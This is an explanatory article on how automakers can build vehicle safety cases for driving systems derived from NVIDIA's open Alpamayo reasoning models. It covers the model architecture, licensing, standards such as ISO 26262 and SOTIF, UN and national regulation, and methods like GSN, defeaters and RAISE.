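# Vehicle safety cases for driving systems built on open third-party reasoning models

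## Open reasoning models and how they reach a car

A driving model is a neural network that takes in video from a car's cameras and outputs a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. Many recent ones are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Engineers build these on a language model that also handles images, so the output can include a sentence or two explaining the path, such as that the car is slowing because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Since December 2025 the chip company NVIDIA has published the trained weights of several such models, under the name Alpamayo, for anyone to download. An automaker can adapt one and build it into a vehicle.

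The automaker then has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, usually by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one is hard even for engineers who trained the driving system themselves. It is harder with a downloaded model, because an outside developer chose the training data, may have kept most of it private, and may have no obligations to the automaker.

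How much a safety case must prove depends on how much of the driving the car does itself. The industry measures this on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, defined by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time and step in without being asked. This counts as driver assistance, however capable the software is. At Level 3, the system drives alone in some conditions and the human may look away, but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human fallback and must bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Only a Level 5 vehicle, which nobody sells, would work everywhere. The others have an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. For example, a robotaxi service's ODD might be one city's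 streets, below 60 km/h, in any weather except snow. Its safety case would cover only those conditions.

### From camera frames to a planned path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design of Alpamayo 1, which was originally called Alpamayo-R1. Later versions keep the same outline. By default, the first models take four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds. They also receive the car's recent motion and, optionally, a text instruction. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so sixteen such images make 2,560.

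The language model processes all of this as one sequence and then writes its explanation, one token at a time. NVIDIA calls this text Chain-of-Causation; the general term is a reasoning trace. Each training example contained a driving decision from a closed list (yield, follow the vehicle ahead, shift within the lane and so on), followed only by causes that were already visible at the moment of decision. One trace from a construction site reads, "Ego is nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", where "ego" means the car itself.

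A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert can access everything the matching layer of the language model stored while processing the images, the motion history, the prompt and the trace. The trace is therefore only one of several influences on the path, and the architecture does not force the path to agree with the trace.

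The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Take the controls *u* that a recorded vehicle actually applied, and some random noise *ε*. Blend them in proportion *t*, between 0 and 1:

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tu

The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict the direction *u* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the real controls. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the predicted direction to reach a plan. Different starting noise can lead to a different plan for the same scene.

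The controls are 64 pairs of acceleration *a* and curvature *κ*, spaced Δt = 0.1 s apart. A simple motion model converts them into positions. At each step, speed follows vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔt, and heading changes by roughly κᵢvᵢΔt. This gives a path of 64 points reaching 6.4 seconds ahead. Ordinary control software then steers along the path while the model starts on the next frames. NVIDIA chose controls over raw positions because sensor noise in the positions often disrupted training, and because controls produce a path that a vehicle could physically drive.

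Writing out reasoning takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the driving. In NVIDIA's tests on difficult recorded scenes, a half-billion-parameter model that wrote reasoning traces came within 0.868 m of the human's path on average, against 0.994 m for a version that only drew paths. (Both figures use the best of six sampled paths, but a car drives only one.) In 75 simulated scenarios, the share of runs that left the road fell from 17% to 11%, which the paper reports as a 35% improvement. Close encounters went from 4% to 3%, which is not a measurable difference given error margins of two to three points. NVIDIA's own reference page on Alpamayo later attributed the 35% improvement to close encounters, a small error that would matter if someone copied it into a safety case.

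### The Alpamayo releases

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Terms | Hardware figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | December 2025 | 10 billion | Non-commercial at first, OpenMDW-1.1 since August 2026 | Needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 | 717 ms per frame on a workstation card |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 | About 72,000 MiB of memory on a data-centre card |
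| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Later than the August licence announcement | 160 to 190 ms on an in-car computer |

The licence terms changed more than the design did. The original model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), allowed only non-commercial use and offered commercial licences on request. In August 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers fine-tuning, derivative models and commercial redistribution, and extended the same licence to the older models. An automaker that passes the model on has to keep the licence text and the notices of origin, and can lose its rights if it sues over patents or copyright. Otherwise, the licence lets it sell cars that use a model derived from Alpamayo without further permission. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that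 reasons out loud*, NVIDIA gives the model away because it sells the in-car chips that the smaller versions run on.

Speed is the harder constraint. NVIDIA timed the original design at 99 ms from camera pixels to path on a workstation graphics card, including 70 ms to write a 40-token trace. It also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention, though the paper does not give the distance. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 717 ms for the published Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of card. At 50 km/h, a car covers about ten metres in that time. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in model size and camera input. NVIDIA's paper lists no model size beside its 99 ms figure, and many of its experiments used a half-billion-parameter model with two cameras.

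Li and colleagues reduced the figure to 151 ms, still on a workstation card. They reused the computation for frames the model had already processed, drafted several tokens of the trace at once, skipped some of the action expert's steps and stored the language model's weights at lower precision.

Alpamayo 2 Super, as published, needs too much memory for NVIDIA's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, which has 64 GB. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), reports a peak of 72,115 MiB, about 76 GB, with seven cameras. Alpamayo 2 Edge is the version for Thor, and it saves time in routine driving by writing a reasoning trace only when the scene requires one. The summary of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives Edge's delay on Thor, from camera pixels to planned path, as 160 to 190 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels between two and three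 metres in that time. NVIDIA gave a design rate of ten cycles per second when it announced Edge in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). With a delay of at least 160 ms, the computer can complete a cycle every 100 ms only if it starts on new frames before it has finished with the old ones.

### Open weights and fully open models

Developers of "open" models differ in how much they release. Alpamayo has open weights, so anyone can download the trained network and the code to run it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training recipe and evaluations, so that outsiders can rebuild it and find out why it behaves as it does. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, makes this distinction and notes that NVIDIA had released neither the 80,000 hours of driving data used to train Alpamayo 1 nor the training recipe.

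NVIDIA publishes recipes for adapting the finished models, along with some data, though much less than it holds. Its public driving dataset contains 1,700 hours, while Alpamayo 2 Super was trained on about 115,000. The public set includes roughly 2,000 human-checked reasoning labels, and the private set about 3.7 million reasoning traces.

KE:SAI's own model is fully open. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's, and plans a path from the front camera without writing any reasons. The group trained it on about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day, using a single machine with eight data-centre cards, and published a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures. It scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. An automaker that wants a model it can inspect completely may therefore not have to accept worse driving, at least in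 simulation, but it does have to give up the reasoning traces.

About 1,650 of those hours come from NVIDIA's public dataset. According to NVIDIA (2026), the dataset's licence can be revoked, forbids redistribution and lasts 12 months from download. A car stays on the road for about fifteen years, so an automaker that wanted to re-examine the training data after a crash might no longer have the right to hold it.

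Groups other than NVIDIA also produce driving models. *Alpamayo-R1* surveys many academic ones, including OpenDriveVLA, AutoVLA and SimLingo. Chinese models include ReCogDrive, which the carmaker Xiaomi worked on, and Impromptu VLA, from Tsinghua University and Bosch. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) cites Impromptu VLA by its full title, which includes the phrase "open weights and open data". These are research models, tuned largely to public benchmarks. An automaker would need to check each model's licence, since academic releases often rule out commercial use, as NVIDIA's did at first.

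Chinese open models are also used earlier in the supply chain, to develop other models. The language model inside Alpamayo 1 was trained partly on driving explanations that NVIDIA's engineers distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA names Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as an example of the models that generated its automatic labels. An automaker that downloads Alpamayo therefore relies on other outside developers as well as NVIDIA.

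### What an automaker can do with a download

NVIDIA presents Alpamayo 2 Super as several tools in one, and the safety case depends heavily on which of them the automaker uses.

In the use furthest from the car, the model runs only in the data centre, as a teacher or labeller. The automaker runs it on recordings from its own fleet, and the model writes reasoning traces and marks the relevant objects in the images. The automaker then trains a separate model on those labels. If the labeller tends to miss cyclists at dusk, the second model can learn the same fault from the training data, even though an inspector would find none of Alpamayo's weights in the car.

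Closer to the vehicle, the automaker can continue training the downloaded weights on its own driving data (fine-tuning). It can also distil the model by training a smaller one to match its paths or internal features on the same clips. NVIDIA calls distillation the primary use. Both routes produce a new network that only the automaker has, so NVIDIA's published scores apply to the original model. Those scores are a reason to expect the new network to drive decently, but they do not replace testing it.

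Finally, the published model can run in the car. In August 2026 NVIDIA still ruled this out, describing every Alpamayo model then available as a cloud model. That changed in November with Edge, which can run in the car. The network that drives may still differ slightly from the one the automaker downloaded, because making a model fast enough changes it. When Li and colleagues first reused computation from earlier frames, the error of a single predicted path grew by about 0.3 m, and they had to retrain the action expert to remove most of that increase. An automaker that speeds up a model this way has to repeat its tests on the faster version.

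### Download or contract

Instead of downloading the open models, an automaker can buy driving software from NVIDIA under nearly the same name. NVIDIA distinguishes the Alpamayo Open Platform (the free models, simulators and datasets) from the Alpamayo Stack, a complete set of driving software for Hyperion, its reference design for in-car computers and sensors. The names are easy to confuse, since in August NVIDIA still listed "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" among common errors about the product, and two months later customers were announcing that they had chosen the Alpamayo Stack.

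Buying the Stack and downloading model weights have very different consequences for a safety case. A buyer can contractually require the supplier to hand over test results, give notice of changes and help investigate a crash. Someone who downloads weights has only the files and a public forum. Unlike the download, the Stack also combines a reasoning model with conventional perception and planning software and NVIDIA's Halos safety tools, so the learned model does not drive alone. NVIDIA describes that model on its product page only as "in-vehicle reasoning AI", so it is unclear how closely it resembles the downloadable models.

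The large vehicle programmes announced so far look like purchases. The clearest example is Bolt, the European ride-hailing company, which picked the Alpamayo Stack in October 2026 for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the programme will begin in Madrid in 2027 with cars that collect data and carry no riders, and that even this phase needs regulatory approval. Volvo is also taking the Stack, for a system that *Volvo i NVIDIA szykują autonomiczną jazdę od drzwi do drzwi* (iMagazine, 2026) describes as "level 2++". SAE has no such level, and the driver must still watch the road.

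Mercedes-Benz extended its partnership with NVIDIA in the same month, and *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) lists Hyperion hardware and Alpamayo software among the parts. The two companies developed the car's existing city driver assistance together, with NVIDIA again acting as a supplier. NVIDIA also plans to launch robotaxis with Uber on its full software stack, starting in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026).

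Einride, which makes autonomous freight trucks, may be an exception. It writes its own driving software, and Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that it uses Alpamayo for training and validation. The model therefore seems to help train that software in the data centre rather than drive the truck itself. Potter also notes that none of the European programmes yet runs as a full commercial service on public roads.

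No announcement has yet named an automaker that builds a car on a bare download. NVIDIA reported more than 600,000 downloads by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, its director of autonomous vehicle research, has warned against treating downloads or experiments as confirmed production use. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

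## What a safety case must show

A safety case consists of evidence, claims about a system's safety, and an argument for why the evidence supports those claims. The evidence might include simulation results, a hazard analysis and logs from a test track. Engineers can easily leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them. Suppose a car handles 10,000 simulated pedestrian crossings without a collision. That supports a claim about real streets only if the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones, and the safety case has to give reasons to think they do.

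Carmakers cite several other documents when they describe a car as safe. A certificate records an authority's decision that a vehicle met certain requirements. The authority may have read a safety case first, but the certificate doesn't contain the reasoning. A test report records what a car did in particular tests, so it is one piece of evidence. A safety record is a count of crashes involving cars already on the road. It can be the most convincing evidence, but a new feature has no record, and after a software update the old record may be a poor guide. Crash counts also mean little unless the company reports how far the cars drove, as the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out to regulators.

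### An example: a city-driving feature

A hypothetical automaker downloads Alpamayo 2 Super and distils it, using recordings from its own cars, into a two-billion-parameter model that fits on an in-car computer. The new model runs a driving feature whose ODD is the streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The automaker first sells the feature at Level 2, where the driver has to keep watching the road. It then wants to offer it at Level 4, where the person in the driver's seat can read or sleep. Nobody would then be watching for a bad plan, so the safety case has to show what replaces the driver's attention.

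The top claim is that the Level 4 feature is acceptably safe within its ODD. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles engineers use to define "acceptably". For example, the new system might have to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces, or its benefits might have to outweigh any new risks. The automaker then has to turn the principle into something it can test, such as a maximum rate of injury crashes per million kilometres.

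Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram starts with the top claim and branches downwards until every branch ends in evidence.

| GSN element | Shape | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The feature is acceptably safe at Level 4 within its ODD |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | One city, up to 50 km/h, rain but no snow |
| Strategy (how a goal divides into smaller ones) | Parallelogram | Argue separately about each way the driving model could cause harm |
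| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The cameras stay clean and correctly aligned |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of 5,000 simulated left turns across traffic |

Solid arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet, so a reviewer can quickly see the gaps. But the diagram can't show whether the argument is good. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that GSN gives little guidance on judging the quality of evidence, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

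The example automaker's argument rests on five premises:

1. The automaker knows the model's origin and limits well enough. NVIDIA chose the driving data that trained Alpamayo 2 Super, and most of that data is private.
2. The automaker has found the conditions that make the model fail. A cyclist riding out of low sun might be one.
3. The tests cover the driving that the cars will meet, including situations too rare to turn up in a few weeks of test drives.
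4. An independent layer catches the errors that remain. This could be a simpler program that uses radar to check whether the planned path is clear, and brakes if it isn't.
5. The automaker finds failures in service and fixes them in time. The cars have to report near misses, and the automaker has to be able to retrain the model without NVIDIA's help.

An automaker that trained its own model would need the same five premises. Using a downloaded model directly weakens the first, which makes some of the others harder to support. Engineers with the training data could count the examples of cyclists at dusk, but without it they have to discover any shortage by testing. Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another, but only for some errors. A radar check might stop the car from hitting a parked van that the model overlooked, but it would not stop the car from driving through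 a red light onto an empty junction.

A sixth premise, that the model's reasoning traces are usable evidence, is optional because the automaker could argue from the car's behaviour alone. If traces reliably showed the real causes of the planned path, engineers could use them to look for faulty reasoning before release and to investigate crashes afterwards. That would strengthen the second and fifth premises.

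### Defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. One remedy is to record defeaters, which are reasons some part of the argument might fail. Chen and colleagues describe Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that makes defeaters a formal part of the case. The team must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk, one that remains after all the safety measures.

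A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The third premise, that the tests cover the driving conditions the cars will meet, is open to all three. If a test car comes across a tram-only street and the test set contains none, the claim is false as it stands. If the simulator darkens the image to represent rain but never puts drops on the lens, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that passes every test for rain and every test for roadworks could still fail at roadworks in the rain, so the claim doesn't follow from the test results even if they are correct.

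Vague defeaters are easy to produce, and a reviewer can do little with them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) worked with 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two industrial safety cases. One case was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. One defeater for this case was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine-learning system, so engineers might be unable to predict how it would fail. The same objection would apply to almost any downloaded driving model.

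Two experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered. The black-box objection got 2 for its reason, but 1 for describing the flaw and 0 for location, because it didn't identify a specific claim. A better defeater for the example automaker would be that the driving model and the radar check's object classifier were both trained on labels written by Alpamayo 2 Super. Both might then miss the same cyclist, which undermines the fourth premise's claim that the check is independent. An engineer can investigate this by tracing the labels' source.

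The two experts often disagreed. On why the problem mattered, they gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. Rohlinger and colleagues compared this with the agreement they would expect by chance, given how often each expert used each score. That came to about 57%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, combines the observed rate pₒ with the chance rate pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

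A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts' highest kappa was 0.44, for location. Kappa was low partly because both experts gave most defeaters the top score for their reason, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Even so, an automaker can't assume that an outside assessor will share its view of which doubts are serious. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to score defeaters more consistently, but they trained it on the same experts' judgements, so it could repeat their mistakes.

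### What the standards cover

Much of the evidence in a vehicle safety case comes from engineers' work to meet industry standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A camera that can't pick out an obstacle in poor light is a typical SOTIF problem.

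ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components, including checks on the quality and coverage of training data, and monitoring of the AI while the car is in use. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what the case has to address and largely leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer. ISO/TS 5083 draws the other ISO standards together for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

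Most of a driving model's dangerous mistakes are SOTIF problems, because a neural network that misreads a scene is usually running as its engineers built it. An automaker that relied on ISO 26262 alone could miss them. Under that standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards below A are labeled QM, for quality management, and the standard requires no special safety measures for them.

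Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe a hazard in a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The software misclassifies the road as within the ODD and switches the feature on. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver is still responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis found that the same event could cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and so needed a further assessment of the remaining risk. At its Level 2 launch, the example automaker could likewise rate the driving model QM because a human is watching, and still have a dangerous product.

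Complying with all these standards would not be enough to show that the system is safe. Chen and colleagues argue that compliance alone is a weak justification for end-to-end AI, where one learned system goes from sensor data to driving decisions, because validated standards for it don't yet exist. The automaker also has to make its own safety argument about the model.

### Who requires a safety case

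The most direct legal requirement for a safety case comes from the United Nations, and it was not yet in force at the end of 2026. On 24 June, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The manufacturer must submit a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

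The first of these, draft UN Regulation No. 185, has not yet been adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. It would enter into force the same day, around the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) put this about a month after the June vote, which was too early.

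The UN rules include few tests with fixed pass marks and rely more on the safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after sale, as the chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The system has to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Consumer Reports objected that this standard means little until regulators decide how to measure it. The detailed guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft, due for discussion in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

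These rules apply only to systems that do all of the driving. The example automaker's Level 2 version would come under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, which requires manufacturers to pass certification and scenario-based tests. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that those tests focus on driver monitoring and safe handover of control. The automaker could therefore put its distilled model on European roads before having to defend a full safety case for it.

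Since 2022, European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their hazard analysis and safety design, and authorities audit how the companies manage safety. The documentation and audit cover much of what a safety case would contain, although the regulation doesn't require the material to be organized as claims, argument and evidence. It also gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. As adopted, the regulation covered only small production runs.

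In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The Act leaves the details of what an applicant must submit to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

US federal law had no safety case requirement as of mid-2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts once cars are on the road, through defect investigations and enforcement. In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement are expected to start the process of adopting the rules but can decline in writing. Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to require an independent review of any safety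 case, warning that the case could otherwise become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Lawmakers had not settled the matter by June, when *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), from the law firm Covington, told companies they would still have opportunities to influence vehicle-safety policy. Meanwhile, the administration has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July it was also working on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

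### RAISE, a method for driving models

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a way of writing safety cases for driving models that take instructions in ordinary language. They tried it on SimLingo, a model of about one billion parameters from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. SimLingo drives with a single camera in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and a user can tell it to turn left or speed up.

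A model that takes instructions can receive dangerous ones. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained its model to recognise them. Half of the training samples showed a rule-based program driving normally. The other half paired an instruction with the path that would carry it out, and some of those paths were unsafe, such as driving onto the pavement or into a traffic cone. In half of these pairs, a flag required the model to follow the instruction regardless, so that it would learn what the words meant. In the rest, about a quarter of all training samples, the flag was off and the model had to decide whether the instruction was safe and reject it if it wasn't.

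RAISE starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, the step in ISO 26262 that produces the ratings from A to D. Yu and colleagues listed five functions of SimLingo, including processing the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also listed nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They worked out what could happen in these situations if a function failed, and rated the harm by severity, likelihood and controllability. To this ordinary hazard analysis, RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the user gives a harmless instruction.

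The results go into two reusable argument templates, which Yu and colleagues call patterns. In the Reject Instruction pattern, the main goal is that the system rejects dangerous instructions. The pattern divides this goal by driving situation, so one smaller goal might be that the car refuses to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it. The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern does the same with the goal that the system accepts safe instructions. An engineer fills in the details of a particular system, divides the goals further, and attaches evidence to each of the lowest-level goals.

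A safety case needs both patterns, because a car that refused every instruction would fully satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify the second by noting that SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, but that reason comes from the simulator's scoring system. A better reason on a real street is that a car is dangerous if it won't pull over when a passenger is having a heart attack.

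For the example automaker, RAISE covers only part of the problem. Alpamayo models can take text instructions, but the automaker could leave that function out of its city feature, and both patterns would then hardly apply. Even without instructions, the model could still miss a cyclist. The nine situations also describe only what the car itself is doing, so the automaker would have to add darkness, rain, roadworks and the behaviour of other people from its own analysis of what makes the model fail.

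### What a case set in a simulator leaves unproved

The top goal of the SimLingo case is that the model is "sufficiently safe to use". The results in the SimLingo paper don't support this for any use outside research. Renz and colleagues tested the model on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions changed what it saw next. The model completed 67% of the routes successfully, far more than earlier models, but failed on roughly 70. Failures at that rate do no harm in a simulator. On real streets, the same rate would mean a failure every few hundred metres, though the benchmark routes are deliberately harder than average driving.

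In a separate test, SimLingo followed about 73% of the instructions it received while the flag was on. This measures how well it follows instructions, including dangerous ones that no car should carry out. To support the goal of rejecting dangerous instructions, the automaker would need a different test, with the flag off, that counts how many dangerous instructions the model accepted and how many safe ones it refused in each driving situation.

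Yu and colleagues state that their case applies to the simulator. Their GSN diagram lists as context that SimLingo runs in CARLA, that it uses a camera as its sensor, and that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A GSN goal holds only within its context, so an automaker that moved the model to a real car would have to replace these entries and check all the evidence that depends on them. The entry on random behavior, for example, would not hold for real pedestrians, who make eye contact, hesitate, and step out because they expect the car to stop. SimLingo's training labels have a similar weakness, because the software decided whether an instruction was safe by checking for collisions while the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths, as if none of their drivers would react.

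The simulator evidence also doesn't show that the model can interpret images from a real camera, or that it can run fast enough in a car. Renz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and that language models add delay. To use simulation under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to show that its simulator is a credible substitute for the road, for example by running the same manoeuvres on a test track and comparing the results.

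Yu and colleagues plan to extend RAISE to ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, which their two patterns don't yet cover. The patterns require someone to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in a given situation. For example, "Stop here" is safe beside an empty kerb but dangerous on a level crossing, where a passenger may say it without noticing the rails.

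## Relying on a model someone else trained

The first premise of the example automaker's safety case is that the company knows enough about the model's origin and limits. Origin matters because a gap in the training data can cause the system to fail on the road. UL, which publishes UL 4600, gives the example of a training set that lacks one kind of animal. The model may fail to detect that animal or mistake it for something else, and nobody finds out until a car encounters one.

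Carmakers have long used software they did not write, such as operating systems and compilers, and ISO 26262 gives them several ways to justify using it. They can rely on the supplier's safety work, their own assessment of the finished software, its record in service or, for tools, their ability to catch errors in the output.

### Four routes for accepting outside work

A safety element out of context is a component that a supplier develops to ISO 26262 without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier replaces the missing information with justified assumptions and derives the component's safety requirements from them (Cristal Standards, *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context*, 2026). For example, the supplier of a steering controller might assume that the car will cut the controller's power within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal.

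The integrator, the company that builds the component into a car, has to check those assumptions. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* lists the steps. The integrator confirms that the assumptions hold in the real car and that the component's specification matches what the car needs. It then verifies that the component runs correctly on the target hardware and tests it with the rest of the system. It also has to remove parts the car doesn't use, such as a spare network protocol, to avoid testing them.

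Component qualification is for software that already exists. The integrator specifies what the software must do in the car, then gathers evidence that it does so, including when it receives faulty inputs. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the draft of the specification ISO/PAS 8926, extends this to software whose developer did not follow ISO 26262. Engineers classify the software by how uncertain they are about its development and by how much its complexity could hide faults. A company can also set a limit on complexity. The draft calls software above that limit "excessively unmanageable" and recommends against using it.

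A proven-in-use argument relies on service history. The automaker shows that the same component, or a very similar one, has run in the field for long enough without safety-related incidents. For level D, the most demanding in ISO 26262, the incident rate has to be below one per billion hours. If incidents arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The standard requires 70% confidence, so at the limiting rate this chance may be no more than 0.3:

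T ≥ −ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ hours

A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than three years to build up that record.

The last route, confidence in a software tool, applies to software that helps make the car but doesn't run in it. Engineers first work out whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the car or hide one, and then how likely they are to notice it. If they could easily miss a dangerous error, they have to qualify the tool. UL (2024) lists ways to do this under various standards, including a long history of successful use, a review of the developer's process and built-in error detection. IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, sorts tools into three classes. A text editor for requirements is T1, because its output never contributes to the running program. A testing tool is T2, because it can miss a fault but not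 create one. A compiler is T3, because its output becomes part of the program.

### Labelling, training and driving

An automaker that uses Alpamayo only to label recordings can treat it as a tool. The labels shape the weights of the network in the car, so the labeller, like a compiler, can introduce errors into the finished product, and the automaker needs a good way of catching wrong labels. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super's labels with expert annotations on 8,000 internal clips, using an internal model to score them, and reported a similarity of 0.652, against 0.450 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. This is evidence that Alpamayo labels better than Qwen3-VL, but the scores don't measure how often its labels omit a road user such as a cyclist.

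The automaker has to find that out by auditing its own labels, and random checks can easily miss rare conditions. If cyclists at dusk appear in one clip in 2,000 and reviewers check 1,000 clips at random, the chance that they see no such clip is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. It would be better to collect several hundred dusk clips with cyclists and check all of them. But the reviewers must not use Alpamayo's labels to find these clips, because the search would skip the cyclists that Alpamayo missed.

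Using the same model for training and evaluation creates a further problem. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super both to teach smaller models and to evaluate their output. If a smaller model learned a mistake from Alpamayo, Alpamayo would then score that mistake as correct. An automaker can use Alpamayo for both jobs only if it has a separate source of correct answers, such as human reviewers.

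None of the four routes really fits fine-tuning or distillation. Both produce a new network, and the automaker is its developer. The automaker could qualify the original weights as a component, but fine-tuning would then change them. For distillation, it can treat the teacher as a tool and audit its output, but it still has to make a full argument for the student.

When the published model itself drives the car, the automaker can treat it as a safety element out of context only if the developer built it to ISO 26262 and published its assumptions of use. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 2 Super contains no such claim. The automaker could write the assumptions afterwards, but NVIDIA didn't design the model to meet them. The automaker also can't remove functions that the car doesn't need, such as answering questions about a scene, because Alpamayo 2 Super uses the same language model for those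 answers and for planning a path.

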